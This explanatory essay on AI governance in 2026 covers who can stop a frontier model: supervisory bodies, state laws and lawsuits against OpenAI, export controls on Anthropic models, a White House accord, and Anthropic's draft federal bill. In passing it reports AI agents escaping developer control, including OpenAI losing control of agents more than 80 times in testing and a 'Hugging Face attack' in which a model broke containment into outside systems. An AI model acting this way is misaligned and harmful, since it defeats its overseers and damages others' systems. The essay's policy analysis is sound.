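A supervisor might also come to see things as the lab does. It would depend on the lab's staff to explain the evidence, and its own employees might hope to work at the lab later. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a waiting period before anyone on the supervisor's team could take a job at the lab. They also suggest that no contributor should provide more than 20% of the independent body's money, so it would need at least five contributors. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only labs to join, at least 60% would have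 to come from elsewhere. Asset owners such as pension funds would also contribute under the proposal, but many of them own shares in AI companies and may want those companies to grow quickly.

The first lab to accept all this would put itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. Publishing a list of who can overrule whom would reveal no technical secrets, but a lab that admitted its chief executive could overrule everyone might get worse headlines than one that said nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that customers and investors will prefer labs that answer such questions, and concede that otherwise the first lab accepts the disadvantage without any benefit. To reduce this risk, they propose that the stop authority take effect only after a set number of labs have signed. But this, like Anthropic's conditional promises, would let every lab wait for the others. The evaluator agreements give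 some reason for hope, because Anthropic went first and OpenAI followed within five weeks, though on weaker terms.

Naming one owner could also shift responsibility for a company's mistake onto one person. A chief executive who wanted a risky launch could make Lind its owner and let her take the blame. People in her position might then approve only what was easy to defend, as a surgeon can keep his patients' death rate low by refusing the sickest ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge how the owner made the decision instead of how the release turned out, and to examine the conditions she worked under. They also insist that the owner be senior.

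When a decision can't wait, it is harder to guarantee that someone senior will make it. Under a rule of naming only the people who made the decision, the OpenAI staff on call on 27 June would have taken the blame for a misunderstanding that much of the company shared. A fairer record would also name the executive who decided what training those staff received, how much they were told about earlier warnings, and whether they could stop the evaluation without asking anyone.

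## What can governments demand or halt?

Governments can make a lab disclose what it knows, submit to an audit, pay a fine or stop. A lab that ignores a court order breaks the law, whereas ignoring METR risks bad publicity. The new American state laws on frontier AI rely mostly on disclosure. In June 2026 the federal government forced two of Anthropic's models offline using export controls, which were not designed for that purpose.

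### Disclosure, audits and fines

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, published while SB 53 was still a bill, reported that its main provisions would require large developers to publish their security policies, disclose risk analyses, report security incidents within 15 days and share internal assessments with the state in confidence. The law also protects some whistleblowers. These duties make a leader's decisions easier to criticise, and breaking the company's published rules can now cost up to $1 million each time. But the law does not give the state a say in whether a model is released.

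New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus among the states that labs should have to implement and publish safety frameworks.

Illinois goes further in SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, though often only afterwards. A lab that released a model every four months would release three between audits. The auditors may also need checking. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and the 2025 version of the state's AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state.

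The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include Claude and the models behind ChatGPT. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. A chief executive who expected a delay to cost $5 billion might still prefer the fine. But the Commission can also ask a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine it for refusing. The lab could still use the model for its own research in America.

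### The states go to court

State attorneys general have also used older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He accuses the company of misleading the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major lab has found.

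According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the state's demands for information by telling Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The state wants $2,500 for each violation it proves from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If the court counted 80 violations, they would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. Unless the court counts by user, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more to Altman than the penalty.

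In late September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. His motion names Altman personally, and Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if his intentions were genuine. But an order would probably have no force outside Florida, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. In October, eight states brought coordinated suits against OpenAI, mainly over harm to children and other vulnerable users, according to PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*.

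Uthmeier's motion relies on OpenAI's own warnings. He quotes Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Holding a chief executive to his words is reasonable. But if warnings become evidence in lawsuits, lab heads will have a reason to say less about their fears, and the public would know less about the danger.

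### Three weeks without Fable and Mythos

The federal government got a much quicker result in June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the order concerned foreign users, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone to avoid the risk of breaking it. Access stopped on 12 June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and customers could use the models again the next day.

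This is the clearest case in which an outside body made a frontier lab withdraw a model, and no board or evaluator is known to have done the same. It is also the best argument for limiting governments' power to do so. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had forced the shutdown without public explanation. The administration had already told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology. It may have had a sound security reason in June, but because it didn't publish its reasons, outsiders couldn't tell whether the halt was justified or political.

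### The White House accord

Three months later the administration chose a much gentler approach. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The accord is one page long and voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

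Each company promised internal controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government doesn't appoint the auditor and that the accord sets no common testing method. The signatories acknowledged that these measures might one day become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

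On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the same January date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord had not yet produced any audits to judge.

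Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety committees and outside evaluators. The accord could change more at Meta and xAI, although Zuckerberg or Musk can replace the directors who would make up a committee there. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking a voluntary promise would be enough to endanger the public.

### Anthropic's draft bill

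In June Anthropic called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). On 16 October Politico revealed that the company had been showing a draft federal law to a few congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe. The thresholds are the same as in SB 53, with more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

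Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the labs periodically. A lab could pay its evaluator, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department.

According to Wiblin, the Commerce Secretary would next have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to the federal district court in Washington, DC. The government would have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would prevent it. The judge would give no special weight to the department's opinion. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

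The main rival is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed in July. It uses the same figures for deaths and damage.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders a halt | A federal judge, at the Commerce Secretary's request | The Commerce Secretary |
| When a court examines it | Before the halt | Generally only after a final order |
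| What the court asks | Whether the government has proved its case | Whether the Secretary acted arbitrarily or unlawfully |
| How long it lasts | 45 days, then a new case | Up to 45 days provisionally, then 90 days, renewable |
| Who approves the evaluators | They register with the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department licenses them |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop a model on a preliminary judgement, and without warning if the danger was too imminent to allow one. The lab would have ten days to ask for a hearing, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose would conduct it. A model could be offline for 135 days before the order first had to be renewed, and the lab generally could not go to a judge during the first 45.

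Anthropic had resisted a power of this kind before. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, relaying unnamed sources quoted by Punchbowl, reports that senators from both parties were close to proposing a bill of their own, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up. One of the company's reported objections was to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

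### What the states would lose

Under Anthropic's draft, states could no longer require labs to publish their safety plans, undergo independent evaluation or report incidents. This would undo most of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their rules protecting children and whistleblowers, and people could still sue for harm under state law.

The draft also mentions a state's power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin points out that, as written, this clause isn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so states would keep the power. He infers that Anthropic meant to remove that power, since the clause would otherwise have no purpose.

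That is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic was telling California. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for ideas on AI safety, and Anthropic responded in a document dated 15 October, the day before Politico's story. It proposed letting the state's attorney general ask a court to pause a model's release, internal use or further development if an independent check confirmed a risk of catastrophe, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). Anthropic also wanted a state-run fund to pay the evaluators, while its federal draft let labs pay them directly. Perhaps it wanted California to have these powers only until Congress passed a law, since in June it had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law".

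OpenAI's submission, five days later, put more of the responsibility on developers. It proposed a legal requirement for them to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. OpenAI noted that no single button can stop every AI system. A lab might have to end a training run, isolate an agent or cut off its access to a network, and it can't always switch off copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. These distinctions are useful, but the developer would usually be the first to decide whether a threat had arisen, and OpenAI's staff misjudged that on 27 June.

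### Would the government ever use it?

Wiblin's main objection is that Anthropic's process is so demanding that labs would in practice decide for themselves whether to continue. He can't tell whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as a "present or impending" risk under the draft.

The standard of proof matters a great deal when the possible harm is so large. Suppose a halt would cost a lab $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost society $100 billion. A judge who compared only the expected costs would favor a halt once the chance of catastrophe passed 2%. If the judge instead required proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the lab could continue until that chance passed 50%.

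*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects strong criticisms of the draft and some milder reactions. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the draft directs the court to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer but gives no matching instruction about the danger of letting the model run. He thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, asked how Anthropic could still think its ideas from June were sufficient after the Hugging Face attack. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He particularly disliked that auditors would not need licences, because they might compete for work by being easy on the labs.

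Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft was discussion text that left out some of what Anthropic wanted, and that its thresholds came from California law. He agreed that the bar for a halt must not be so high that the government never uses the power, but thought a power this great needed protection against abuse. He also pointed out that a court could stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally, and that labs would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. The reporting rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack, whose damage was far below the threshold for a halt.

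Cimino compared the process with emergency powers over workplace safety. That comparison helps his critics because, as thezvi notes, the workplace law lets a court order a halt before the employer has had notice. Anthropic could have copied that feature and still required a judge to order the halt.

Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state law so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. Wiblin replied that this still wouldn't let a state halt anything itself. The eight states suing OpenAI are already asking judges to bar further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards.

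### More than one person who can ask

Kelsey Piper, a journalist, concluded from the draft that Anthropic was terrified of letting the executive branch stop it at will. The events of June give that fear some basis, and Wiblin partly shares it. He thinks hostile officials could use a broad power to extract political concessions from Anthropic while ignoring dangerous research elsewhere. He also warns against giving control of AI companies to the people who already control the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

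But requiring more proof doesn't help if the responsible official refuses to bring the case. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring it to the same Washington court. Suppose the Commerce Secretary would seek a necessary halt 60% of the time, and each of three attorneys general would do so 50% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the four would seek it rises from 60% to 95%.

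More petitioners would also make more mistakes, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each of the four had a 10% chance of wrongly trying to stop a safe model, and they decided independently, at least one would try about 34% of the time. A judge who rejected nine out of ten of these attempts would cut wrongful halts to about 3%. But the decisions may not be independent, since attorneys general of the same party might all act, or all stay silent, for the same political reasons. Even so, adding petitioners while keeping the judge addresses both the fear of abuse and the fear of neglect, whereas Anthropic's draft mostly addresses the fear of abuse.

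According to the Hungarian news site 444, Jensen Huang opposes new laws and would let companies decide for themselves whether to release new versions of their models. His approach avoids political abuse, and the company usually knows its model best. But it relies on the leader having doubts, and an overconfident leader has too few. It also does nothing about a lab whose leader is less careful than Huang expects.

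Amodei is uncomfortable with private control and has said he would accept "the right combination of governments" instead. His company's draft would have given the power to decide to one secretary and one court, and made that power hard to use. The critics are right that he would still have made nearly all the decisions himself, though he could reply that he never offered to submit to one administration's whims. As Wiblin argues, even a company that trusts itself completely should want someone to be able to stop a more reckless rival.

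Amodei's outline of 30 November is closer to what he says he wants. Under it, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the law could block training or release if capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safety. A lab would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. That is a substantial change from the October draft. However, Amodei called the proposal "an early outline", and as reported it doesn't specify who could ask for a halt or how much they would have to prove.

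Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI permanently, answered, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Congress has not passed his ban or any of the milder bills, and a new Congress convenes in January. Until Congress acts, a federal official who wanted to stop a dangerous model quickly would probably have to use export controls again.
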